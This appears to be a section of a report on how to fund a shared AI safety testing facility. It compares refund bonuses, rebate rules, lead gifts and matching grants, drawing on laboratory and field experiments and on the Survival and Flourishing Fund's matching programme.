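Organisers often reassure funders by promising a smaller project if the full one proves too expensive, but this can make the full project harder to fund. For example, two funders might each gain $10m from one testing laboratory and another $7m from a second. One laboratory costs $10m and the two together cost $23m. The funders' joint net gain is $11m if both are built and $10m if only one is.

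If they pledge $23m between them, at least one has pledged $11.5m or more. That funder can cut its pledge by $10m and still get the first laboratory. It saves $10m and loses the second laboratory, which is worth $7m to it, so it does better by abandoning the plan for two. Bagnoli and Lipman use an example with the same proportions to show that a single round may have no efficient equilibrium when a project can come in several sizes.

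Their solution is to raise the money in steps, asking for the second laboratory only once the first is funded. This needs even stronger assumptions about how people reason. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992), in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, tested it in experiments and found that groups did not consistently reach the efficient outcome. If the smaller facility would be a poor substitute, the organiser should leave it out of the offer.

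#### Suggesting shares

A target is easier to reach if everyone has the same idea of a reasonable contribution. In the Cadsby and Maynes sessions where contributions ended closer to the target than to zero, 45% of students gave exactly an equal share in the first round, and many others gave close to it. Groups did worse when students had to give all ten tokens or none, since nobody could give an equal share.

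Five similar AI companies could agree on $10m each without much discussion. A mixed group of companies, foundations and governments has no obvious way to split the total, so the organiser should suggest an amount for each funder and explain how it chose the figures. It should also accept other amounts. If a foundation is asked for $10m but can give only $7m, accepting the $7m leaves a gap of $3m instead of the $10m gap that an all-or-nothing request would leave.

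### Money above the target

A funder that fears overpaying has a reason to pledge less, so the organiser should say in advance what will happen to any money raised above the target. Marks and Croson compare three options in *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*: keeping the excess unused, returning it in proportion to contributions, and spending it on more of the good.

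Proportional rebates are usually the best choice for a facility with a fixed cost. If four funders each pledge $14m toward a $50m facility, the extra $6m is returned and each pays $12.5m. A cautious funder can then pledge a little more to guard against a shortfall, knowing that it will get part of the money back if there isn't one. Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem still holds under any rebate rule in which pledging another $1 never increases the rebate by more than $1.

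*Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision* compares six rules in a laboratory experiment, some of which award the whole excess to one contributor by lottery. Only the proportional rebate led people to pledge amounts that reflected what the good was worth to them, both individually and as a group. This helps an organiser who wants to estimate demand for a second facility.

Spending the excess makes more sense if extra money would clearly improve the facility, for example by paying for another year of operation. The organiser should still name the use beforehand and cap the amount, because a funder that expects its extra $2m to go on something it doesn't want will withhold the $2m.

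### When nobody knows how much is enough

A builder can estimate the cost of a testing facility, but nobody knows how much research would make advanced AI safe. Uncertainty about the target can remove the incentive to contribute, even when the group would gain by paying the highest amount that might be needed.

Suppose the facility could cost anything from $40m to $60m, with every amount equally likely, and the funders must spend the money before they find out. Each extra $1m raises the chance of success by five percentage points. For a funder that values the facility at $16m, this is worth $0.8m, so it would rather keep the $1m. All five funders reason this way, so none of them contributes. Together they would have gained $20m by paying the full $60m.

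If the cost were certain to lie between $47.5m and $52.5m, each extra $1m contributed would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which would be worth $3.2m to each funder. A contributor would then have good reason not to cut its share. In this example, cooperation becomes impossible when the range of possible costs is wider than the $16m the facility is worth to one funder.

Experiments on climate change show the same pattern. In the first, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) told participants the target. They gave students in groups of six €40 each and asked each group to put a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one did, and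 at 10%, none did. Even a known target is therefore not enough if people don't expect to be hurt by missing it.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten play a game in which they could avoid a catastrophe only if their contributions reached a threshold. Players could exchange proposals and pledges beforehand. When they knew the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When it could be anything from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and failure was all but certain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little to reduce cooperation. In a second experiment, published in 2014, cooperation often survived when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and broke down when it was wide.

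These players were students, and a few AI funders with expert staff might reason more carefully. That wouldn't remove the problem, however, because a funder in the $40m–$60m example is right to hold back. An ordinary refund wouldn't remove it either. An organiser can't promise to return the money if total spending turns out to be "too little to make AI safe", because nobody would know when a refund was due.

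The organiser can instead ask for money for a defined deliverable, such as a facility that can test the largest current models for four years at a quoted price of $50m. Funders then know how much money is needed, though they still don't know how much the facility will reduce the risk. Uncertainty about the benefit did little to reduce cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and each funder can account for it when estimating the facility's value.

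If the price is still uncertain, a design study may be the best use of the first $1m. Narrowing the price range from $20m to $5m could allow all five funders to support a project that none of them should support now. The study needs separate funding, because the organiser can't refund money it has already spent on engineers.

A defined deliverable works only if a smaller amount would buy much less, which isn't usually true of a research fund. The organiser could still promise to return everything unless the fund raises $20m, but the threshold would be artificial. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, tested such thresholds in a game that people played only once. Imposed thresholds were ineffective at best and often made things worse, whatever the refund. A research fund with $12m in pledges and a self-imposed target of $20m would have to return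 money that could have paid for 30 grants of $400,000.

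## Paying a bonus to those who pledge early

A refund protects a funder's $10m if the round for the $50m testing facility fails, but it gives a funder who expects failure no reason to pledge. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed adding a *refund bonus*, an extra payment to everyone who pledged if the round misses its target. He called this a *dominant assurance contract* because, under the right conditions, pledging is each party's best choice whatever the others do. In *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he describes it as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses.

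### When all five funders have to pledge

Suppose the organiser asks each of the five funders for $10m and will build the facility only if all five agree. A sponsor promises each pledger $1m if the round fails.

| What the other four do | Gain from pledging | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| All four pledge | $6m | nothing |
| At least one refuses | $1m | nothing |

Pledging is better in both rows, so a funder doesn't have to guess what the others will do. "Nobody pledges" is no longer an equilibrium, because any funder could collect $1m by pledging alone. If all five pledge, the sponsor pays nothing. The most it can lose is $4m, if four pledge and one refuses.

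In theory the bonus only has to exceed the cost of making a pledge. If that cost is $250,000, as estimated earlier, a bonus of $300,000 would be enough, and the sponsor would risk only $1.2m.

Much of the mechanism's effect comes from its all-or-nothing rule. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* points out that nobody can free-ride on a project that needs everyone, with or without a bonus. The bonus instead addresses doubt about whether the others will join.

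### When four funders are enough

Funders may not believe the all-or-nothing rule. Four contributions of $12.5m would also pay for the facility, and an organiser offered $50m is unlikely to refuse it. In a small example from the forum post, someone tried to raise $2,500 in play money to add a dark mode to the website Manifold, fell short, and added it anyway.

Suppose the round succeeds with either four or five pledges, and the pledgers split the cost equally. A funder that expects the other four to pledge gains $16m by abstaining and $6m by joining, so pledging is no longer always its best choice. The bonus doesn't change this, because a successful round pays no bonus.

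The bonus still prevents the funders from settling on a round in which nobody pledges. In each stable outcome, four funders pledge and one free-rides, but every funder would prefer to be the free-rider. If they can't agree on which one it will be, each may pledge with the probability that leaves it indifferent between pledging and abstaining.

| Bonus for each pledger if the round fails | Chance that each funder pledges | Chance that at least four pledge |
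|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 31% |
| $1m | 65% | 43% |
| $2m | 68% | 49% |

Even with a $2m bonus, the round is more likely to fail than succeed. In a Foresight Institute talk, *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok gave a more hopeful answer to this objection, saying that everyone signs up for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold. That is plausible if funders can see the pledges come in, but once three have pledged, the remaining two are in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to pledge fourth.

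The newest experiment by Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tests a similar problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and an owner who holds out can earn more than those who agree. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a refund bonus increased sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. Bonuses can therefore help even when some parties can free-ride.

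### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

Zubrickas proposed a different version in 2014. Funders choose how much to pledge, and each receives a fixed percentage of its pledge if the round fails. With a 20% bonus, a funder that pledged $10m would receive $2m.

A bonus that grows with the pledge helps with rounds that stall partway, like the earlier one that stopped at $40m. A funder that expects the round to fail can collect a larger bonus by pledging more, so the total rises towards the $50m target. When the total is close to the target, at least one funder will gain more by completing the facility than by collecting its bonus.

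That last step works only if the bonuses are not too large. A funder prefers success if its gain from the facility, after paying its share, is greater than its bonus. Across all the funders, the total bonus must therefore not exceed the facility's net value. With $50m of pledges and a net value of $30m, the limit is a 60% bonus. A 20% bonus comes to $10m, well below that limit.

A larger bonus also means the shares have to be closer to equal, because a funder paying much more than the others would rather see the round fail.

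| Bonus rate | Total bonus on $50m | Most that one funder would pay | Least that the fifth funder could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | $16m | nothing |
| 20% | $10m | $13.3m | nothing |
| 40% | $20m | $11.4m | $4.3m |
| 60% | $30m | $10m | $10m |

At a bonus rate of 60%, the only equilibrium is an equal split. Zubrickas proved that an organiser who knows the good's total value can choose a rate that leaves just one efficient equilibrium, even if contributors value the good differently.

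But an organiser who overestimates that value can do harm. If each funder values the facility at only $12m, the facility's net value is only $10m. With a 40% bonus and pledges just under $10m each, a funder would gain about $4m from failure and $2m from success. The 20% bonus would be at the limit. An organiser who is unsure what the facility is worth to funders should keep the rate low.

### The 2021 crowdfunding experiment

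Cason and colleagues ran the fullest test of refund bonuses, a two-minute crowdfunding game with groups of ten students and a target of 300. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to him or her, between 20 and 100. On average a project was worth 600 to the group, twice its target. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge. Two projects with different bonus terms competed for their money simultaneously.

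Cason and colleagues mainly compared no bonus, a 20% bonus on all pledges, and a 20% bonus only on pledges made in the first minute. They also tried several other versions on a smaller scale.

| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns | Share that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 43.5% | 86 | none |
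| 20% of all pledges | 220 | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of first-minute pledges | 230 | 67% | 50 | 13 |
| 10% of first-minute pledges | 90 | 49% | 58 | 9 |
| 6 for pledging at least 30 | 90 | 63% | 37 | 15 |
| 3 for pledging at least 30 | 90 | 50% | 35 | 10 |

Both 20% bonuses clearly increased the success rate. The difference between their success rates could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost 40% less because fewer pledges qualified and fewer campaigns failed.

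The bonus of 3 was 10% of an equal share of the target (30), the same proportion as the $1m offered on a $10m pledge to the testing facility. The success rate was only six or seven percentage points higher with this bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. A bonus of 6, equivalent to $2m, worked better. In the laboratory, bonuses that were large enough in theory often had little effect.

In the same proportions, an early 20% bonus on a $50m round would cost its sponsor about $2m on average. If the bonus also raised the chance of success by 23.5 percentage points, it would be worth about $7m to the five funders, who together gain a net $30m from the facility. The real effect could be smaller, because the facility is worth only 1.6 times its cost, while the students' projects were worth twice theirs.

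### Why early pledges mattered

In theory, the timing of pledges shouldn't affect whether a campaign succeeds. Suppose one of the five funders pledges $4m in the first week. The gap falls from $50m to $46m, but the most that funder will still add also falls, from $16m to $12m. All five together would now add at most $76m instead of $80m, which is still $30m more than the project needs.

This argument depends on the refund. If the $4m were an unconditional gift, the funder would treat it as already spent and might still pay up to $16m to get the facility. An early gift would then improve the project's chances.

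The students didn't behave as this theory predicts. Without a bonus, successful campaigns had raised an average of 209 after one minute, compared with 129 for those that failed. When others had been slow to pledge, students were less likely to pledge in the second minute. Cason and colleagues think the students took a slow start as a sign of free-riding and held back in response.

Campaigns that offered the early bonus had raised an average of 234 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 for the others, and people kept pledging after the bonus expired. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that timing made the difference. The best test of timing compares the two 20% bonuses, and their success rates were too close to tell apart.

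When all pledges earned a bonus, students waited until the last few seconds to pledge. Cason and colleagues measured when each campaign's funding gap first became small enough for one student to gain by closing it alone. Of the campaigns that got this far, half had 10 seconds or less left when the bonus was available throughout, compared with a median of 62 seconds with the early bonus. Each extra 10 seconds left at that point made success about 8% more likely.

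Success rates fell over the session under every set of rules, as students increasingly left their pledges until the end. Expert funders may learn to wait too. But five funders have months instead of seconds to pledge and can phone one another, so they should find it easier to avoid a last-minute mix-up. The early bonus is more useful to them as a reason to finish reviewing the proposal sooner than as a way to prevent such mix-ups.

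### Other laboratory evidence

Cason and Zubrickas ran two earlier experiments. In 2017 they studied groups whose members all decided at the same time, and varied the size of the group, the size of the bonus and what people knew about one another. In 2019 they let people pledge over time and varied the number of projects. The 2021 results aren't independent of the 2019 study, because 80 of the 280 participants in the 2021 analysis came from that study.

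Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) interpret the 2017 results less favorably in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, saying the study generally found no significant improvement over a plain refund, except in special conditions and during certain periods.

Their own experiment used groups of five to seven people, closer to the number of funders a testing facility might have. Participants could pay for several units of a shared good, and an equal share of each unit cost 10. A bonus of 14 for anyone who offered at least 14 raised the success rate for the first unit from 80% to 95%, and for the second from 53% to 77%. A bonus of 10 for offering at least 10 made no clear difference to the success rate for either unit.

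Each bonus was as large as the pledge needed to earn it. For the testing facility, that would mean a bonus of $10m or more for each funder. The organiser lost money under four of the five bonus schemes.

The experiment also showed that people tend to pledge exactly the minimum that earns the bonus. When the minimum was 10, 47% of offers were for 10. An organiser who pays a bonus on any pledge of at least $5m may therefore receive several pledges of $5m. Setting the minimum at a fair share avoids this, although a foundation that can afford only $7m would then earn no bonus.

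### Bonuses outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues also ran a field test, which they describe as the first of its kind. In 2014 they wrote to 2,000 households in Rhode Island, asking them to help pay farmers to delay mowing a hayfield so that bobolinks, a type of songbird, could nest there. They randomly divided the households into five groups of 400. Two groups received an ordinary appeal with a refund, and the other three could also earn a bonus of $20 or $40 by pledging at least $40 or $60. Anyone who pledged had to enclose a cheque for the full amount.

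About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable, and only 67 households replied. The proportion that gave was 3% to 5% without a bonus and 2% to 6% with one, and standard tests showed no significant effect. In a more elaborate statistical model, bonuses appeared to encourage some households and discourage others, but 67 replies are too few to confirm this. Some people also found it strange that a charity would offer to pay them if it failed.

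This appears to be the only randomised field test. A later journal version, *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2021), bases its conclusions on the laboratory results.

Other real uses have been small. The 2023 forum post lists four earlier attempts. Only one clearly succeeded, raising $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science. An appeal to fund a book review failed after receiving nine of the ten $25 pledges it needed.

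The post's author then sought $629 for a month's work on EnsureDone, a platform for such contracts, offered a refund bonus, and received nearly three times that amount. Most of the money came after Tabarrok promoted the appeal on his blog, so the result is weak evidence of the bonus's effect. The private city of Próspera in Honduras has also used refund bonuses to fund local public goods, but there was no comparison group. When Tabarrok announced a guide to the subject in August 2026, in the Marginal Revolution post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, he still relied on laboratory evidence.

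### What an offer reveals about a project

A bonus costs its sponsor money only if the round fails. An organiser with a strong project should therefore be more willing to offer one than an organiser who expects funders to find serious flaws. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 2025) compares the bonus to a product warranty, which is cheaper to offer on a reliable product.

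They tested the idea with 168 participants, who took turns as inventors and investors. A project went ahead only if two investors each put in $1. If the project was good, each investor received $3, and if it was bad, they lost their money. An investor who stayed out earned a certain $1.50. Inventors knew whether their project was good, while each investor had only a 25% chance of being warned about a bad one. If only one investor joined, an inventor who had offered a bonus paid that investor $1.

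In some sessions inventors chose whether to offer the bonus, and in others a computer assigned it at random. When inventors chose, investors funded 46% of good projects, compared with 17.5% when the bonus was random. They funded about 13% of bad projects in both cases. The bonus therefore attracted investors partly because the inventor had chosen to offer it.

Inventors offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Good projects made up 43% of the total, so they made up 63% of projects with a bonus and about 24% of those without. Inventors with good projects earned an average of $2.39 when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, so some missed an opportunity by not offering one.

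For the testing facility, the bonus offer would reveal most if the organiser paid for it and funders had an independent way to spot a bad design, such as an engineering review. If a foundation sponsors the bonus, the offer shows only what the foundation thinks. Failure could also result from budget cuts unrelated to quality, so even a strong team might not risk offering the bonus.

### Who would sponsor the bonus

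A new testing facility is unlikely to have $4m to spare, let alone the nearly $10m that a 20% bonus could cost if pledges fell just short of the target. The 2021 experiment suggests that bonuses can pay for themselves if the target is above the true cost. With a target 10% above cost and a 20% bonus on early pledges, an organiser would have kept an average of 16.4 per campaign after paying bonuses, compared with 15.4 without bonuses and 3.1 with a 20% bonus on all pledges.

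This is a poor plan for a shared safety good. Funders who have seen the facility's budget won't accept a target of $55m, and an organiser running a single round can't use profits from successful campaigns to cover a failure. A large foundation could spread the risk by sponsoring bonuses for many projects.

Coefficient Giving might be a suitable sponsor of the bonus for a facility that takes no more than half its money from any one source. It would pay the bonus only if the facility didn't get built, so the bonus couldn't make the facility dependent on it. Liu and colleagues suggest presenting the bonus as similar to a challenge grant, with a patron thanking people who tried to reach the goal.

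One of the five funders could also be the sponsor. If it promised $1m to each of the other four and then refused to pledge, it would lose its $6m gain from the facility and owe up to $4m, so the others would have good reason to believe it intended to pay its share.

### Pledging in the hope of failure

A bonus might attract funders that don't want the facility and pledge only to collect the money. With a $1m bonus on a $10m pledge, a funder that places no value on the facility expects to gain only if the chance of failure is above 91%, or above 83% with a $2m bonus. If it guesses wrong, it helps the project by paying $10m towards the facility.

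The risk is greatest near the deadline, when a pledger can see that a round is almost certain to fail. Commenters on the forum post expected people to study past campaigns and then pledge to current ones that were too far behind to recover. Paying the bonus only on early pledges makes this harder. The organiser should also require pledgers to deposit the money or sign a binding agreement, because a funder that can withdraw its pledge risks nothing.

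A small group of funders could exploit the sponsor in another way. Four could pledge and collect bonuses of $1m each while the fifth refused, and all five could then fund the facility in a second round. A year's delay costs them $20m in total, so the $4m in bonuses would exceed the cost of the delay if they finished the second round within about ten weeks. With bonuses of $2m each, they would have about five months. Five funders who know one another could arrange this, unlike students playing anonymously in a laboratory. The sponsor can protect itself by holding the bonuses for a year and cancelling them if the same funders pay for the facility during that year.

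Even honest funders may be uncomfortable accepting the money. A foundation might not want to explain why it received $1m from a failed charity appeal, and commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether US law would treat the contract as a security. The sponsor could instead let each pledger direct its bonus to another AI safety project. A foundation would value this nearly as much as cash, because it would have given the money away anyway. A company would probably value it less, so the sponsor should ask each funder which form of payment would influence its decision before setting the terms.

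## Using matching money and lead gifts

A foundation that sponsors a refund bonus pays only if the round fails. Most large funders would rather pay for success, usually through a lead gift or matching. A *lead gift* is a large contribution that the organiser announces before asking anyone else, with no matching condition. *Matching* is a promise to add a set amount for each dollar that others give. Field experiments mostly favour the lead gift, although fundraisers have long treated matching as the stronger incentive.

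### A $20m gift or a $20m match

Suppose a large foundation offers $20m towards the $50m testing facility, on top of whatever the five funders pay. It can give the money at the start or match their contributions dollar for dollar until the $20m runs out.

| The five funders have pledged | Total with a $20m lead gift | Total with a $20m match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | nothing |
| $10m | $30m | $20m |
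| $20m | $40m | $40m |
| $30m | $50m | $50m |

The match saves the five funders no more than the gift would, because the facility has a fixed cost and they have to find $30m under either offer. A match does lower what a donor pays for each dollar that reaches the project. If the matcher adds m dollars to each dollar given, that dollar costs the donor 1/(1 + m) dollars, or 50 cents with a one-for-one match. But this doesn't reduce the total the five funders have to raise.

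The two offers differ mainly in the early weeks. When the five have pledged $10m, the round with a lead gift has reached 60% of its target and the round with a match only 40%. In the crowdfunding experiments, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered, so the extra $10m from the lead gift may help a lot at this stage. But a lead gift is also riskier for the foundation, because if the round collapses, it can't get back any of the gift that the organiser has already spent.

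The price of giving matters more for a research fund with no minimum size. In the earlier example of the AI Safety Fund, a $400,000 project was worth $100,000 to each of eight supporters, so each got 25 cents of benefit from every dollar it gave. A one-for-one match raises that to 50 cents, but a supporter that counts only its own benefit would come out ahead only if the matcher added more than $3 to each dollar. A smaller match can sway only funders that were already close to giving.

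### Why giving first can help, and why it can backfire

In 1998, the economist James Andreoni gave one explanation for lead gifts. Enough early money, which fundraisers call *seed money*, makes the remaining funding gap small enough that one donor would fill it alone, so everyone giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

Each of the testing facility's five funders would pay at most $16m, so the lead gift must exceed $34m before any one of them would cover the rest alone. A gift of $20m still helps because it cuts each funder's equal share from $10m to $6m. A funder without a refund then needs less confidence that the others will contribute.

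A very large lead gift can give funders a reason to wait for one another. If the foundation gives $35m, the remaining $15m is a single-payer good, and the five funders may enter a war of attrition, each waiting for another to pay. Even with the $20m gift, two funders can cover the rest while three free-ride. Lead gifts therefore work better when funders doubt one another's commitment than when each hopes another will pay.

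A second explanation, from a 2003 model by Lise Vesterlund, is that a lead gift signals a project's quality. When a foundation investigates a project and then gives it $20m, other funders can see that it judged the project worth funding, and can rely on its investigation instead of repeating it. This could shorten delays caused by a shortage of grantmakers. The gift has to cost the lead donor a lot to be a credible signal, because a donor that wants others to contribute has a reason to exaggerate the project's merits. The signal is also less useful to an AI company with its own engineers than to a small foundation with none.

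A funder can also go first to pay less. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that when people contribute to a shared good one after another, an early contributor can commit to a small amount and leave the rest to those who follow. In his model, the group ends up with no more of the good, and sometimes less, than if everyone had chosen at the same time.

Suppose the facility's five funders decide in a fixed order with no outside help, each can pay only once, and each will pay if it at least breaks even. The last three would pay up to $48m between them, so the first funder can give nothing, the second gives $2m, and the last three pay $16m each and gain nothing. A small "lead gift" from a funder that could afford much more may be a similar attempt to leave the cost to later funders. It works only if the others believe the first funder won't add more later, which is hard to believe of a foundation that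 usually does.

### Lead gifts against matches in the field

List and Lucking-Reiley designed their university appeal partly to test Andreoni's theory. The appeal also tested refunds. They divided the 3,000 households into six groups and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. In the letters, they said the university already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money.

| Seed money announced | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
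|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

More households gave, and their gifts were larger. The refund had a much smaller effect, raising total contributions by about a fifth. Fundraising manuals of the time advised collecting 20% to 50% of the goal before announcing the campaign publicly. For the testing facility, that would be $10m to $25m.

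This experiment can't separate Andreoni's explanation from Vesterlund's, because more seed money both shrank the gap and made the project look better supported. Huck and Rasul came closer in *Matched Fundraising* (2010). They worked with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, which wrote to 14,000 customers to raise money for workshops for disadvantaged children. The workshops had no fundraising target, so there was no gap for a lead gift to close.

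One group of customers received an ordinary appeal. A second group learned that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000. The other two groups learned that the donor would match each euro they gave, with 50 cents for one group and one euro for the other, up to a total of €60,000.

| Offer | Average gift | Average received, including any match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift | €132 | €132 |
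| 50-cent match | €101 | €151 |
| One-euro match | €92 | €185 |

The lead gift raised the average gift by 78% without changing the share of people who gave. It more likely worked by signaling quality than by bringing a funding target closer, since no project depended on reaching a total. Adding a match to the same donor's money made people give less. Apparently they cared about how much the workshops received and let the matcher cover part of it.

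Other tests had similar results. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, compared announcing an unconditional gift with offering to match donations, in letters to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Announcing the gift increased contributions and matching didn't, although Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, note that the estimates were imprecise. A later analysis of the opera experiments, by Huck, Rasul and Andrew Shephard, also found that simply announcing the lead gift raised the most money from donors.

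Unlike these donors, who were giving tens or hundreds of euros or dollars, a funder considering $6m towards a facility can expect to decide whether the project goes ahead. It can also phone the lead donor and ask what its staff found, which the people who received the opera's letter couldn't do.

### How much new money a match brings

A one-for-one match can raise less than one extra dollar from other donors per matching dollar. The ratio is the extra money raised from other donors divided by the match paid. If an appeal with a $5m match raises $7m from other donors, and would have raised $6m without the match, the match brought in $1m, a ratio of 0.2.

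Karlan and List report their experiment in enough detail to calculate the score. An American civil liberties organisation wrote to 50,083 previous donors. It sent a third of them an ordinary letter and offered the rest a match of $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar they gave.

| Match for each $1 given | Gifts per letter | Match per letter | Extra gifts per $1 of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.81 | nothing | none |
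| $1 | $0.94 | $0.94 | $0.13 |
| $2 | $1.03 | $2.05 | $0.10 |
| $3 | $0.94 | $2.81 | $0.04 |

Offering any match increased gifts by 19% on average, but a more generous match did no better than a basic one. The size of the matching pot, which ranged from $25,000 to $100,000, made no clear difference. A matcher who adds $3 to each dollar donated instead of $1 therefore spends three times as much for about the same response. The organisation excluded anyone who had ever given more than $1,000 from the experiment, and the match worked better on people whose past gifts were small.

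A larger body of evidence gives a similar score. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. It found that donors respond strongly to price, meaning that charities receive much more when someone matches the gifts. But most of that increase is the match itself. The paper's averages imply that a one-for-one match raises what donors themselves give by roughly 10% to 18%, for a score of 0.1 to 0.15. The paper also found signs that journals favour studies with strong effects, so the true score may be lower.

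Lead gifts can bring in much more per dollar than matching. In List and Lucking-Reiley's experiment, raising the seed money from 10% to 67% cost $3,400 across two computers and brought in about $2,700 more, or $0.80 for each extra dollar of seed money. The comparison with matching is rough because the causes and donors differed. A lead gift's return also depends on how many people hear about it. Announcing the same $2,000 to twice as many households costs the lead donor nothing extra, whereas a match costs more with every gift it attracts.

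#### Choosing the right comparison

In *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, Epperson and Reif (2017) reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that matches mostly increase the money a good receives without reducing people's own gifts. This seems to contradict the opera result, but the studies compare matching with different alternatives. *Subsidizing unit donations* notes that matching often raises donors' own gifts when the alternative is an appeal with no subsidy and no lead donor.

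In the opera figures, the choice of baseline changes the sign of the match's score. A letter offering the one-euro match brought in about €3.90 in gifts. An ordinary letter brought in between €2.60 and €3.10, which gives the match a score of 0.2 to 0.3. A letter announcing the lead gift brought in about €4.60, which gives the match a score of about −0.2. A funder that has already decided to give should use the second comparison, because it could offer a lead gift instead of a match.

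The other donors' gifts may not change how much the matcher gives. Suppose the matcher in the $7m appeal would have given the project its $5m anyway. A donor that gives $1m expecting to bring in another $1m then adds only its own gift. The match still attracted $1m of new money, but by misleading people. Even when the matcher's condition is real, the donors in this appeal gave $2m more than the match could cover, so removing any single gift of up to $2m would not have reduced the match.

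A donor can ask the matcher what will happen to unclaimed money. The match changes little if that money will go to the same project next year, but if it will go to a different cause, the donor's gift affects where it goes. Large AI funders know one another well enough to ask, and a matcher caught planning to fund the project regardless will have trouble persuading anyone next time.

#### Matching only the increase

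When a lead donor insists on a match, Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* recommends that the organiser match only gifts above a set amount, which can be just above each donor's last gift. In the $7m appeal, if the $6m would have come from returning donors, a match on increases alone would pay $1m instead of $5m. If the match still attracted the extra $1m, its score would rise from 0.2 to 1.

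Basing the match threshold on a funder's last gift gives the funder a reason to give less this year if it expects the same offer next year. A fundraiser can reduce this incentive by using an average of several years' gifts instead. New funders have no past gifts, so the fundraiser has to suggest an amount.

Huck also reports an exception to the general case against matching. In an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, a match raised total giving by 37%, which he attributes to poor donors being much more sensitive to price. Few AI funders are short of money in that sense, though a small foundation near the end of its annual budget might respond similarly.

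### Bringing gifts forward

A project that is losing value while funders wait can benefit from earlier money as well as new money. The economists Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm distinguish *lift*, an increase in total giving, from *shift*, a change in when or where people give. A match that only moves a gift from next year to this year scores zero on the test above, but it can still save a lot of value. For example, the year's delay in the AI Safety Fund's second round may have destroyed as much value as cancelling a quarter of the grants would have.

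The closest evidence on large donors suggests that matches don't do this well. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2016) reports an experiment with 5,675 potential donors to the University of Chicago's business school, most of them graduates. The school estimated that the typical person could give more than $25,000 a year. In autumn 2009, some received an ordinary letter and others received an offer of a one-for-one or two-for-one match on gifts paid before the end of the year. Smaller groups received a signed book, an invitation to a talk, or both.

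The matches produced little extra money before the deadline. But over the next three and a half years, people who received any of the special letters gave about $8,000 more each than those who received the ordinary one. The largest gift, $10m, came from someone in the two-for-one group after the offer expired, so the school didn't match it.

Levin and colleagues suggest that the offers signalled quality, which would explain why people responded after the match had ended. But the result depends on a few very large gifts. Only 15 people gave more than $1m, and the estimated effect shrinks substantially when each of them is counted as giving $1m. Levin and colleagues say they can't rule out luck. Either way, the two-month match didn't get wealthy donors to give sooner, perhaps because they plan large gifts over years.

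Matching can also reduce later gifts. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier in which some students in Zurich were offered a 25% or 50% match on a contribution. The 50% match made students more likely to contribute at the time, but over the longer run students who had been offered a match gave less than those who hadn't. A fundraiser who needs money every year should therefore judge a match on two or three years of giving. A later dip matters less for a facility that needs $50m once, unless the same funders will have to pay its running costs.

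Matches can cause delay before they open, because a donor who hears that one is coming will sensibly wait until its gift can be matched. The organiser should keep the time between the first rumour and the formal offer short, or count gifts made in between towards the match.

### Matches in AI safety funding

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced a matching programme in its 2025 round, which Jaan Tallinn funded. According to SFF, the round recommended $34.3m in grants, of which $9.7m (28%) depended on recipients raising money elsewhere. The programme continued in 2026.

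Under the rules in SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an applicant proposes a matching rate, a target for outside donations and a deadline. It can also ask for some of its money as an ordinary grant. SFF gives higher priority to applicants that accept a match, because it counts the outside donations needed to claim the match as a result of the match. In its example, a $100,000 match attracts another $100,000.

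If AI safety donors behaved like those in Karlan and List's experiment, that match would attract about $13,000 of new money. SFF's rules don't exclude gifts that would have come anyway. A donation promised before the match counts if the money arrives afterwards, and the donor doesn't need to know that the match exists. SFF has other reasons for the programme, such as spreading an organisation's funding across more donors and letting those donors influence how much it receives. A match can serve those aims without raising new money.

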